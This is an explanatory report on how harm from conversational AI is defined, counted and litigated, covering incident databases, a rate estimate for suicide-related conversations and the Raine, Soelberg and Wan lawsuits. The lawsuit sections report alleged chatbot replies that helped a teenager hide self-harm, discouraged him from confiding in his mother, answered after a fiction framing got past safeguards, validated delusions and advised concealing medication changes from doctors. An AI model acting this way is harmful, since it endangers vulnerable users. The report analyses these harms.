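# Evidence of harm from conversational AI: what has been observed and what is only expected

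## How harm from a chatbot can be shown

Conversational AI, commonly called a chatbot, is software that holds a dialogue with a person in text or speech. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, chatbots have reached billions of people, who use them for homework, code and letters, and also for help with chest pains, failing marriages and worries that keep them awake.

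In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) recount news stories from 2024 to 2026 about people, often teenagers, who killed themselves after confiding in a chatbot, often over thousands of messages. Wrongful-death lawsuits followed. Other people have never used a chatbot but have been the target of fraud carried out with one.

Showing that a chatbot contributed to harm is difficult. A family may have every message and still be unable to tell whether the messages affected what happened. Laboratory experiments can be well controlled but may not involve anyone who was harmed. Comparing these kinds of evidence requires a few definitions, and existing definitions differ slightly.

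### Incidents and hazards

Most collections of AI failures take their definitions from one of two sources. One is the AI Incident Database, a public archive that the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Its editors use the definition in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which describes an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The guide says "alleged" because the archive collects claims that others have published and does not rule on them. Roughly, a system is implicated if the particular harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only cause or even the main one, and an entry in the archive is not a finding of legal fault.

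An event counts as "near harm" if harm was about to happen and something outside the system prevented it. For example, a swindler clones a relative's voice, and a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers the money. The editors usually leave out events in which a built-in safeguard worked as intended. They also leave out a chatbot's wrong answer if nobody relied on it.

The other source is the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to physical or mental health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Use includes deliberate misuse. An AI hazard is defined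 the same way, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" such harm. The OECD uses both definitions for its running collection of news reports, as described in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

The two schemes differ on near misses, which Perset and Aranda classify as hazards. The bank employee's rescue is therefore an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard under the OECD scheme.

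Laws also differ in what they count as an incident, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, lists four types of "critical safety incident". One of them, a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, requires no injury. A single user's suicide after months of conversation could meet the European definition but would ordinarily fall outside the Californian one.

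The database's treatment of near misses is the more practical one for chatbots, because a near miss has a date, a person and perhaps a transcript, so it can be investigated in the same way as an injury. An incident is therefore an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or contributed to harm or a near miss. A hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to harm, but there is no sign so far that it has. Harm is observed once somebody has identified a particular person or group who suffered it. It is prospective while people only expect it, based on a mechanism, an experiment or an analogy.

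### Accident, adversarial and institutional harm

Harms also differ by who, if anyone, intended them. Nobody intends accident harm, such as when a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine. Adversarial harm occurs when a person deliberately uses a chatbot to harm other people, for instance a swindler who has it write to two hundred targets at a time. Institutional harm results from the decisions, rules or incentives of the organisation that builds, owns or deploys the chatbot. For example, a firm might cut its safety tests from a month to a week to launch before a competitor, and users might be harmed as a result.

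This division comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts then sorted the risks of AI into misuse, of which malicious use is the clearest case, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They asked analysts to also consider structure, meaning the environment and incentives in which people build and use AI. They meant this perspective to supplement the other two, and it can apply to the same event.

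Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. Nobody intended the death, so the crash was an accident. Better engineers might have prevented it, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

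Institutional harm is a narrower idea than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "structure", which also includes arms races and whole markets, where the risk would stay about the same even if one actor behaved better. Identifiable people at a company decide when to release a chatbot, and a court can ask for their emails.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. In the comments under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about existential risk, Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was at fault. On that reading, institutional harm is close to the opposite of structural harm. Another commenter discussed negligent harm, which nobody intends, as a category between accident and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that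 draws directly on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, acknowledges that a separate category of structural risks would have vague boundaries and overlap with accident and misuse.

One event can involve two kinds of harm. If a swindler uses a chatbot from a firm that knew about the fraud and let it continue, the harm is both adversarial and institutional. Statistics tend to hide this overlap because tables give each incident a single label. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, assigns each incident one primary failure mode and does not count contributing failures. In an early round of coding at the AI Incident Database, annotators marked 72 entries as accidents, a label that does not record how the company had behaved beforehand.

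This division is useful mainly because the evidence for each kind of harm is found in different places. Accidents come to light through users, relatives, reporters and courts. The victim of an attack may never learn that a machine wrote the messages. Mengesha and colleagues found intentional harms especially hard to measure because attackers do not disclose what they do and their failed attempts go unreported. Much of what outsiders know about adversarial harm comes from threat intelligence, which consists of investigators' reports on who is misusing a system, how, and against whom. Those investigators often work for the company whose system is being misused. The documents that would settle a dispute about institutional harm are usually in the organisation's own files.

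### When no single reply is at fault

The database's definition of an incident favors events that happen on a particular day. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls the definition "eventy". A good deal can go wrong with chatbots without any such event. Two years after the database opened, reports that did not fit the definition had piled up in the review queue, and the editors created a second category, the "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or has not yet been detected.

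A chatbot's replies can each look acceptable to a reviewer who sees only one of them, even as the user becomes isolated. Suppose a first-year student, new in town, asks a chatbot whether it is all right to miss a party because she is tired. It answers that rest matters and there will be other parties. A few days later it helps her write a friendly message to get out of a dinner. When she mentions that writing to it is easier than talking to her flatmates, it replies that many people find writing easier, and asks about her day. By spring she has turned down every invitation, people have stopped inviting her, and she talks to almost nobody but the chatbot.

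A trajectory is the whole course of a person's exchanges with a chatbot, in one long conversation or in many. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) also includes the timing and context of the exchanges, any adaptation by the system and the changes in the user, so a chat log records only part of a trajectory. The student's log would contain her messages but would not show that her flatmates had stopped knocking. Trajectory-level harm comes from the trajectory and need not show in any single reply.

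The official definitions barely cover such a case. The OECD's wording includes a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda explain that smaller incidents may accumulate into a serious one, but the student's case has no smaller incidents to add up. Atherton and McGregor accept a "traceable episode" as an incident and list repeated harmful interaction among the things an editor should look for in chatbot cases. They date an ongoing episode from the first harm, but that day is hard to identify in the student's case.

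The chatbot also may not have harmed her at all. Li and colleagues argue that change in a user is not evidence of harm, since people often want advice to change them, and some studies of AI companions report that loneliness eases for a while after use. Anyone who alleges harm has to name an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to the chatbot. If the student was already withdrawing, her use of the chatbot may have contributed to her isolation, been a response to it, or both, and her log could look much the same in all three cases.

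Tests of chatbots rarely reach this far. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark run on 26 language models, scores the reply to the first message of a conversation. Because many harmful behaviours first appear later, it also includes 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the first violation came after the opening. These additions catch violations in later replies, but they would miss the student's case, where no reply is a violation. Five turns are also only a small part of a winter's conversations.

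### Five questions for every case

When people call the evidence in a chatbot case strong or weak, they may have any of these in mind:

1. Does a record of the conversation exist?
2. Does a record of the harm exist?
3. Does evidence establish the link between them?
4. Does anyone know how often it happens?
5. Did anyone observe the build-up over time?

A complete, dated log of a conversation is far better evidence than extracts in a newspaper or a legal complaint, which somebody chose for a purpose. Companies are best placed to keep complete logs, but Sidhu and colleagues note that logging what users write raises privacy concerns, and that companies may be unable to monitor some of the context users supply.

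Some kinds of harm are easier to document than others. A death produces a certificate and a fraud produces a bank statement, but psychological harm, as the OECD's *Name it to tame it* observes, may be less tangible and harder to quantify. An entry in an incident database does not by itself show that the harm occurred, since it may record only that somebody alleged it.

Most disputes are about the link between the chatbot and the harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. One compulsory field records how the AI system relates to the incident, with options that include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error. A chatbot that urges a user towards self-harm would be recorded differently from one that merely fails to mention a helpline. The harm taxonomy of the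 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires a direct link to the system's behaviour, whereas the OECD accepts an indirect one, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Whichever scheme is used, nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot. If a user has a breakdown after months of chatting, the timing alone is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to it.

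Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities: the share of harmful events that anyone reports (*r*), the exposure, meaning how often people are in a situation where the harm could occur (*E*), and the harm per unit of exposure (*h*). The count is roughly *r* × *E* × *h*. Suppose reports of some harm rise from 20 to 60 in a year while use grows fivefold and reporting habits stay the same. Harm per use has then fallen by 40 per cent. If use had held steady and newspapers had reported three times the share of harmful events, the count would also have tripled, with no change in harm per use. A usable question about frequency therefore has to ask how many harmful events occur in a given group of people, in a given situation, over a given period. For harms too private or diffuse for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from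 the companies instead.

To see harm build up, someone must have observed the person more than once, preferably starting before they used the chatbot. A dated chat log helps a great deal, but it records only text, not the person's sleep, work or friendships. Relatives can fill in some of that from memory, but by then they know the outcome, which may affect what they remember.

Evidence that answers one of the five questions well may not answer the others. A widow who finds a year of chatbot messages on her husband's laptop can read the whole conversation, but she can't tell from it how common such conversations are. A company that scans all its chats for signs of dependence can measure precisely how often those signs occur without identifying anyone who was harmed. Neither kind of evidence is an early stage of the other, and the two can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

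## Counting chatbot conversations about self-harm

Nobody keeps a register of people harmed by chatbots. The nearest substitutes are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, whose cases come mainly from news reports.

### How a case gets into a database

People send reports to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. Most submitters come across an article and pass it on. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, so the archive depends heavily on what a small group of people happen to read. It is also growing fast. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used a copy downloaded in March 2025 with 962 incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 about a year later. By mid-November 2026 the newest entry was number 1828, though that number is an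 identifier and not an exact count.

This growth is a poor guide to how much harm is occurring. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database gained between May and July 2026. Eleven fall under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks. At least eight of these concern events from 2024 or 2025, so the database's total for 2025 was still rising in mid-2026. Atherton, who edits the database, also describes noticing some fake election videos in Kosovo and then working backwards through the local press. The batch includes a large group of entries from Kosovo, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

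The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of submitters. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They classify each event first from a summary and then article by article, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. The OECD says this process identifies around ten incidents or hazards from about 1,000 AI events a day, although the same page also gives a daily average of 30.

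In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Many of the hazards are only warnings. The entries for 2 December include Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction, which the software classified as physical harm (death), and a talk the Greek prime minister gave to students about deepfakes.

The monitor also tends to count the same case more than once. The software collects articles about an event for four days and is likely to treat any later article as a new event. A suicide that leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement can produce new articles for years.

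Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into either database as a funnel. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definition. Suppose a sixteen-year-old in Porto tells a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself, and it sympathises and changes the subject. She then hurts herself, hides the marks and never mentions the conversation. Her case never gets past the first step or two. The case of an American teenager whose parents sue the company and speak to reporters passes every step. The databases therefore over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to people who can make themselves heard in English, and they miss most harm that is slow or hard to attribute.

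Classifying the recorded incidents better can't recover those that were never recorded. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a language model to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database for 13 kinds of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* adds psychological harm to an older scheme. The tracker's makers acknowledge that the reports are a biased sample and that the ratings miss diffuse harm.

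### What the entries show about chatbots

Two groups of researchers have read the entries by hand. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, sound or video. They took the incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar archive, and left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it. Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 occurrences, and most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the targets of deepfakes. When a system harmed its own users, it had usually presented a false statement as fact.

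Li and colleagues suggest that some of the gradual harm that archives of incident reports miss, including psychological addiction and isolation, may fall largely on users, so the archives don't show that chatbot users are fairly safe. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong and the owner had suffered badly.

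In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked only at text chatbots and similar applications. They reviewed more than 700 incidents, mostly to find out what could go wrong for companies that deploy these systems. They kept only the 68 cases where the exact conversation, or a large part of it, was public and credible. Misinformation was the most common hazard, at more than a third of the incidents. One category covers chatbots that misguide vulnerable people, for example by encouraging self-harm or failing to direct someone to professional help. But they measured harm by damage to the company, so their figures would miss a conversation that injured a user without damaging the company. In almost 90 per cent of cases, the main damage was to the company's reputation.

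The companies have added little to the record. The database's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8 per cent of new incidents since then had one. For the rest, researchers must rely on the press account and any documents a reporter obtained.

### From twelve entries to four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a rate from this record. They considered conversations in which people in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For 2024 and 2025 separately, they asked in how many of these the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

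A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides. Of the 2025 entries, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad replies, and three were composite reports about a general pattern. The language model also estimated how many instances of harm each entry covered, and its estimates total 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two of the composite reports account for nearly all of the increase, and one of those two covers OpenAI's own statistic on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

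The OECD's monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After Mengesha and colleagues removed the duplicates and composite reports by hand, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Neither database could supply a total, because newspapers almost never report a bad reply unless somebody is physically hurt afterwards. The researchers therefore built their estimate from company statistics and web-traffic data. They started with OpenAI's estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so that share is nearly 1.3 million people a week worldwide.

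The estimate then proceeds as follows.

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, and about 18 per cent of its users are in the United States. That gives 25 million Americans. ChatGPT received roughly three quarters of the web traffic to the main chatbots, so scaling up to all of them gives about 34 million.
2. The same calculation for December 2025 gives about 243 million. Mengesha and colleagues filled in the months between known figures with straight lines.
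3. They applied 0.15 per cent to every week. In January 2024 this comes to about 51,000 relevant conversations a week, and in December 2025 to about 365,000. Added up, 2024 had about 4 million and 2025 about 12 million. This is the exposure.
4. They then estimated how often ChatGPT's default model gave what OpenAI calls an undesired response: about 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.
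5. Multiplying month by month gives about 2.4 million conversations with an undesired reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations in the US | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired reply | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Undesired replies per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The number of bad replies rose by about two thirds while the rate fell by nearly half. If the number of users grew linearly, January to July had fewer than half of 2025's relevant conversations but about 3.2 million of the year's 4 million bad replies.

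Mengesha and colleagues call a falling rate with rising exposure "Mitigating" and a rise in both "Escalating". To test how firmly the data support the classification, they treated all four totals as uncertain, by a factor of 2 for the bad replies and 1.5 for the exposure. A factor of 2 on a total of 4 million means a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 8 million. They then drew many random combinations of possible values and classified 58.6 per cent as Mitigating, 31.6 per cent as Unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent as Escalating.

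The paper's formulas imply that the rate falls in about 82 per cent of the draws and rises in about 14 per cent. The method subtracts the second share from the first and divides the result, about 68 per cent, between Mitigating and Escalating in proportion to those shares. The remaining 31.6 per cent is labelled Unclassifiable. Most of it is a penalty for disagreement among the draws, and only a small part represents a rate that stayed flat, so the percentages for the three categories are not quite ordinary probabilities.

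### What the falling rate depends on

The estimate counts chatbot replies, and nobody knows how many of the 4 million in 2025 were followed by an injury. OpenAI's grading is also stricter than the question Mengesha and colleagues asked, which covered only replies that encourage suicidal thoughts or fail to discourage them. OpenAI marks down any response that does not fully comply with the behaviour it wants, which could include a kind and sensible message that leaves out something OpenAI requires. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis would have to subtract any harm that chatbots prevent, which this estimate does not do.

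The estimate also does not follow individual users over time. The 0.15 per cent is a weekly figure, so someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide every week for two months appears as eight or nine separate conversations. The total would not show whether the replies got worse over those weeks. In a later post, OpenAI calls recognising risk that only becomes clear over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

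The 0.15 per cent figure is uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because rare events are hard to detect. Suppose that 15 in every 10,000 users have such a conversation in a given week. A detector that finds all 15, but also wrongly flags one in 500 of the other users, would produce 15 correct alarms and about 20 false ones. The reported share would be more than twice the true one.

An error of this kind doesn't change the trend. The 0.15 per cent multiplies every figure in the first two rows of the table, so doubling it would double all four totals and leave the rates at 0.60 and 0.33. A change in the true share between the two years would matter more. OpenAI published the figure in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to conversations as far back as January 2024. They cite a survey in which 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information by December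 2025, twice as many as a year earlier. If people also became more willing to confide in chatbots about suicide, there were fewer than 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and the number of bad replies has grown by more than estimated.

The rate falls only because the share of undesired replies, applied in the fourth step, drops from 60 to 20 to 8 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues base these percentages on their reading of tests that OpenAI ran on its own models. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The researchers still apply them to all relevant conversations. Real conversations are probably easier on average than the test cases, so 2.4 million and 4 million probably overstate the number of bad replies by OpenAI's standard.

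Mengesha and colleagues argue that a stable bias cancels out when two periods are compared. If the tests exaggerate the failure rate threefold in both years, the ratio between the years stays the same. This works only if the measure was stable, and there is reason to doubt that it was. OpenAI gave some of its results as graphs or relative improvements, and it gave none for models before GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. The 60 per cent figure for the whole of 2024 is an assumption based on these incomplete results.

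Other figures in the same post suggest a much smaller fall. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. If the October model fails 8 per cent of the time, GPT-4o's failure rate would be about 17 per cent, well below 60. If the fourth step uses 17 per cent and nothing else changes, the rate falls only from about 0.17 to 0.14, while the number of bad replies rises to about two and a half times its 2024 level. That fall is well within the uncertainty that Mengesha and colleagues assumed, so their method would mostly return Unclassifiable. This alternative also mixes results from different tests, so it is no more trustworthy than the original, but it uses the same company's published numbers and shows much less improvement.

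The claim that ChatGPT's replies improved late in 2025 has better support. OpenAI estimates that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm fell by 65 per cent as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on two sets of deliberately hard self-harm tests. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent where the user expressed intent, and from 80.5 to 89.0 per cent where the user wanted instructions. These measures all show improvement, but they all come from OpenAI, and language models graded the tests in the addendum. The clinicians working with OpenAI agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

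Even a solid result for ChatGPT might not apply to other chatbots. The estimate assumes that all chatbots have the same share of suicidal users and the same failure rate, and ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80 to around 60 per cent over the two years. Character.AI, where users talk to invented personas, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues note that such platforms tend to agree with users instead of challenging them, and that most of the publicised suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a part involved teenagers. An average dominated by adults asking ChatGPT for help could improve while things got worse for teenagers on companion apps.

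### Why the method failed for attacks and scams

Mengesha and colleagues tried the same approach on cyberattacks that used AI against large financial firms. Verizon, a telecoms company that compiles data on security breaches, recorded 927 confirmed breaches across the financial and insurance sector in one year and 1,300 in the next. Breaches at firms it could identify as large fell from 117 to 50, probably because different organisations had contributed data. No source distinguished breaches in which the attackers had used AI from other breaches. Exposure was even harder to estimate because failed attacks were not reported, and the researchers declined to classify the trend.

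Deepfake investment scams were hard to count for similar reasons. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Only the 2025 report has a separate section on AI, and about 4,400 of that year's investment complaints mention it. Many victims can't tell whether a video was fake, and most never complain. Older surveys suggest that about 5 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud report it to an official body or a consumer organisation, so there could be about twenty times as many victims as complaints.

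To calculate a rate, the researchers would also have needed to know how many Americans saw such a scam and ignored it. About 249 million American adults are online, but that number hardly changes from year to year and doesn't show how many scams reached them. A chatbot company can count its own users and search their conversations, but nobody has a comparable record of the fake advertisements that people scrolled past. Threat intelligence doesn't provide one either, because it covers only the attackers whom investigators caught.

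### What companies have to report

Counting incidents is much easier when reporting is compulsory, as it is for self-driving cars. Since 2021 the American road-safety regulator has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues could therefore take their counts directly from the reports, which gave 537 crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. According to industry figures, the distance driven grew from about 57 million to 187 million miles, which implies that crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Their method gave Mitigating a weight of 91 per cent for self-driving cars, against 58.6 per cent for the chatbots.

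No law provides anything similar for conversations. The European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as a "systemic risk" must report them to the EU's AI Office, but firms that only deploy such a model have no equivalent duty. Each report can lead to an investigation of that case, but no authority has to combine or publish the reports. The Act also requires some providers to monitor their systems after release, but it does not specify how they should analyse what they find.

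California's SB 53 applies to only a handful of developers and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. Neither law requires incident reports to be made public. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents, or even encouraged them to.

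Even a complete set of such reports would not be enough to calculate a rate, because it would leave out the number of conversations that went well. As Mengesha and colleagues describe them, none of these laws requires a company to publish how many of its users talk about suicide or how its chatbot replies. OpenAI voluntarily released its figures and warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable. As of May 2026, Google had released no equivalent figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

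## The death of Adam Raine and the lawsuits against chatbot makers

Lawsuits concern particular people, unlike OpenAI's statistics, which cover millions of conversations and identify nobody. The families who sue often have the person's messages with the chatbot. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after using ChatGPT for about seven months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

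### What the Raines allege

The most detailed public account is the *First Amended Complaint*, a later version of the parents' lawsuit written by their lawyers at Edelson PC. The lawyers selected the quoted messages to help win the case.

Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, and soon about universities and how to become a doctor. In late autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and empty. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. In December he wrote that knowing suicide was possible calmed him, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people take comfort in imagining a way out. His parents allege that from January it answered his questions about methods in more and more detail. Between 22 March and 4 April he told it about four attempts.

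Some of the early replies look acceptable on their own, but several later ones do not. After the second attempt, Adam asked whether anyone would notice the mark it had left, and ChatGPT suggested how to hide it. Three days later, ChatGPT told him it was wise not to open up to his mother for now. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would stop him, it asked him not to. Near the end, it told him that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. If the excerpts represent the conversations fairly, the harm was only partly trajectory-level, because some of the replies were dangerous on their own.

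In the same excerpts, ChatGPT responded to Adam's most explicit statements of intent by gently advising him to reach out to someone, and then kept talking. Once it gave him crisis resources instead of answering a question, but it answered after he wrote that he was building a character for a story. ChatGPT had offered shortly before to help if he was asking as a writer, so his parents' lawyers argue that it taught him how to get around its safeguards.

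The lawyers also give counts:

- Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT.
- OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The weekly number grew from two or three in December to over twenty in April.
- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

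The weekly flags are the most informative of these figures. If they are accurate, OpenAI's software detected the escalation as it happened, which is rare for harm of this kind. His parents allege that nobody acted on it. The 1,275 mentions are much weaker evidence, because a reply urging a user to call a suicide helpline counts as a mention just as a reply discussing a plan does, and chatbots usually write more than their users.

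The lawyers link the rise in use to a change OpenAI made to its self-harm rules in February 2025. The timing fits, but Adam was also getting worse in those weeks, and that alone could have led him to use the chatbot more often. One user's record isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### What OpenAI disputes

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. The company argued that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also pointed to risk factors he had described from the years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts.

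OpenAI objected in its public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context, but it did not call the messages fabricated. The company gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and added in December that the Raines wanted only part of them to stay sealed.

The hundred referrals and the quoted replies can both be real, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and later the same day advise a boy against talking to his mother. Their importance to the case depends on when the referrals came and what ChatGPT wrote next. The full transcript would help Adam's parents if the referrals became less frequent as he got worse. If they continued to the last night and he dismissed them each time, it would help OpenAI, though the other replies would still matter.

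The two sides disagree less about Adam's earlier history than they seem to. Edelson PC's own excerpts include a message in which he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven, about five years before that spring, so the danger did not begin with ChatGPT. ChatGPT may still have contributed, since someone already at risk can be easier to push. But the risk of suicide also rises through the teenage years regardless of chatbot use.

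OpenAI also blames the way Adam used the product. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its argument that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" caused or contributed to any harm. This argument is about responsibility, so OpenAI could win on it even if the judge and jury believed that the replies had affected him.

By early December 2026, the Raine case had not gone to trial, and no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was in place (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Under coordination, one judge handles the questions the cases share, but each family keeps its own claim. The original motion covered eight of the twelve suits. In five of those eight, relatives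 are suing over the death of someone aged between 16 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

### Three cases with different gaps

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours with ChatGPT over several months, according to *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts* (the title names the wrong state), an announcement by Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate. Soelberg believed people were watching him. When he asked ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation, it produced a mock medical report that put his risk of delusion near zero.

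Only part of this conversation is public, and OpenAI has withheld the rest. The public part is good evidence that ChatGPT confirmed false and frightening beliefs. Hagens Berman also alleges that ChatGPT first echoed Soelberg's suspicions and later began to supply new ones, but the excerpts are not enough to establish whether this is true. A complete, dated log would show whether Soelberg or ChatGPT introduced each belief. It would also show how often ChatGPT disagreed with him, which his estate's lawyers have no reason to publicize.

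The estate of Soelberg's mother and his own estate have sued separately. OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to throw out the second suit as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he refused in April 2026, because whether ChatGPT caused her death by encouraging delusions is not quite the same question as whether it caused his that way. The same messages might have contributed to one death and not to the other. Soelberg had also been through a divorce and struggled with alcohol, and either could have mattered more for his suicide than for the killing.

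Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since she was fourteen. She was about to lose her job and feared that her anti-seizure medicine was affecting her speech and concentration in interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less of it. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision. Her parents allege that it then drew up a plan for stopping completely over about 25 days, advised her to hide the change from a doctor, and explained away her confusion and memory gaps as her brain adjusting. She reported a seizure on 9 February and died on about 12 February.

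The county medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis used when nothing else explains the death of a person with epilepsy. Her parents allege in their complaint that the level of medicine in her body was a fifth of the lowest effective amount, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Her neurologist told *The New York Times* that he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

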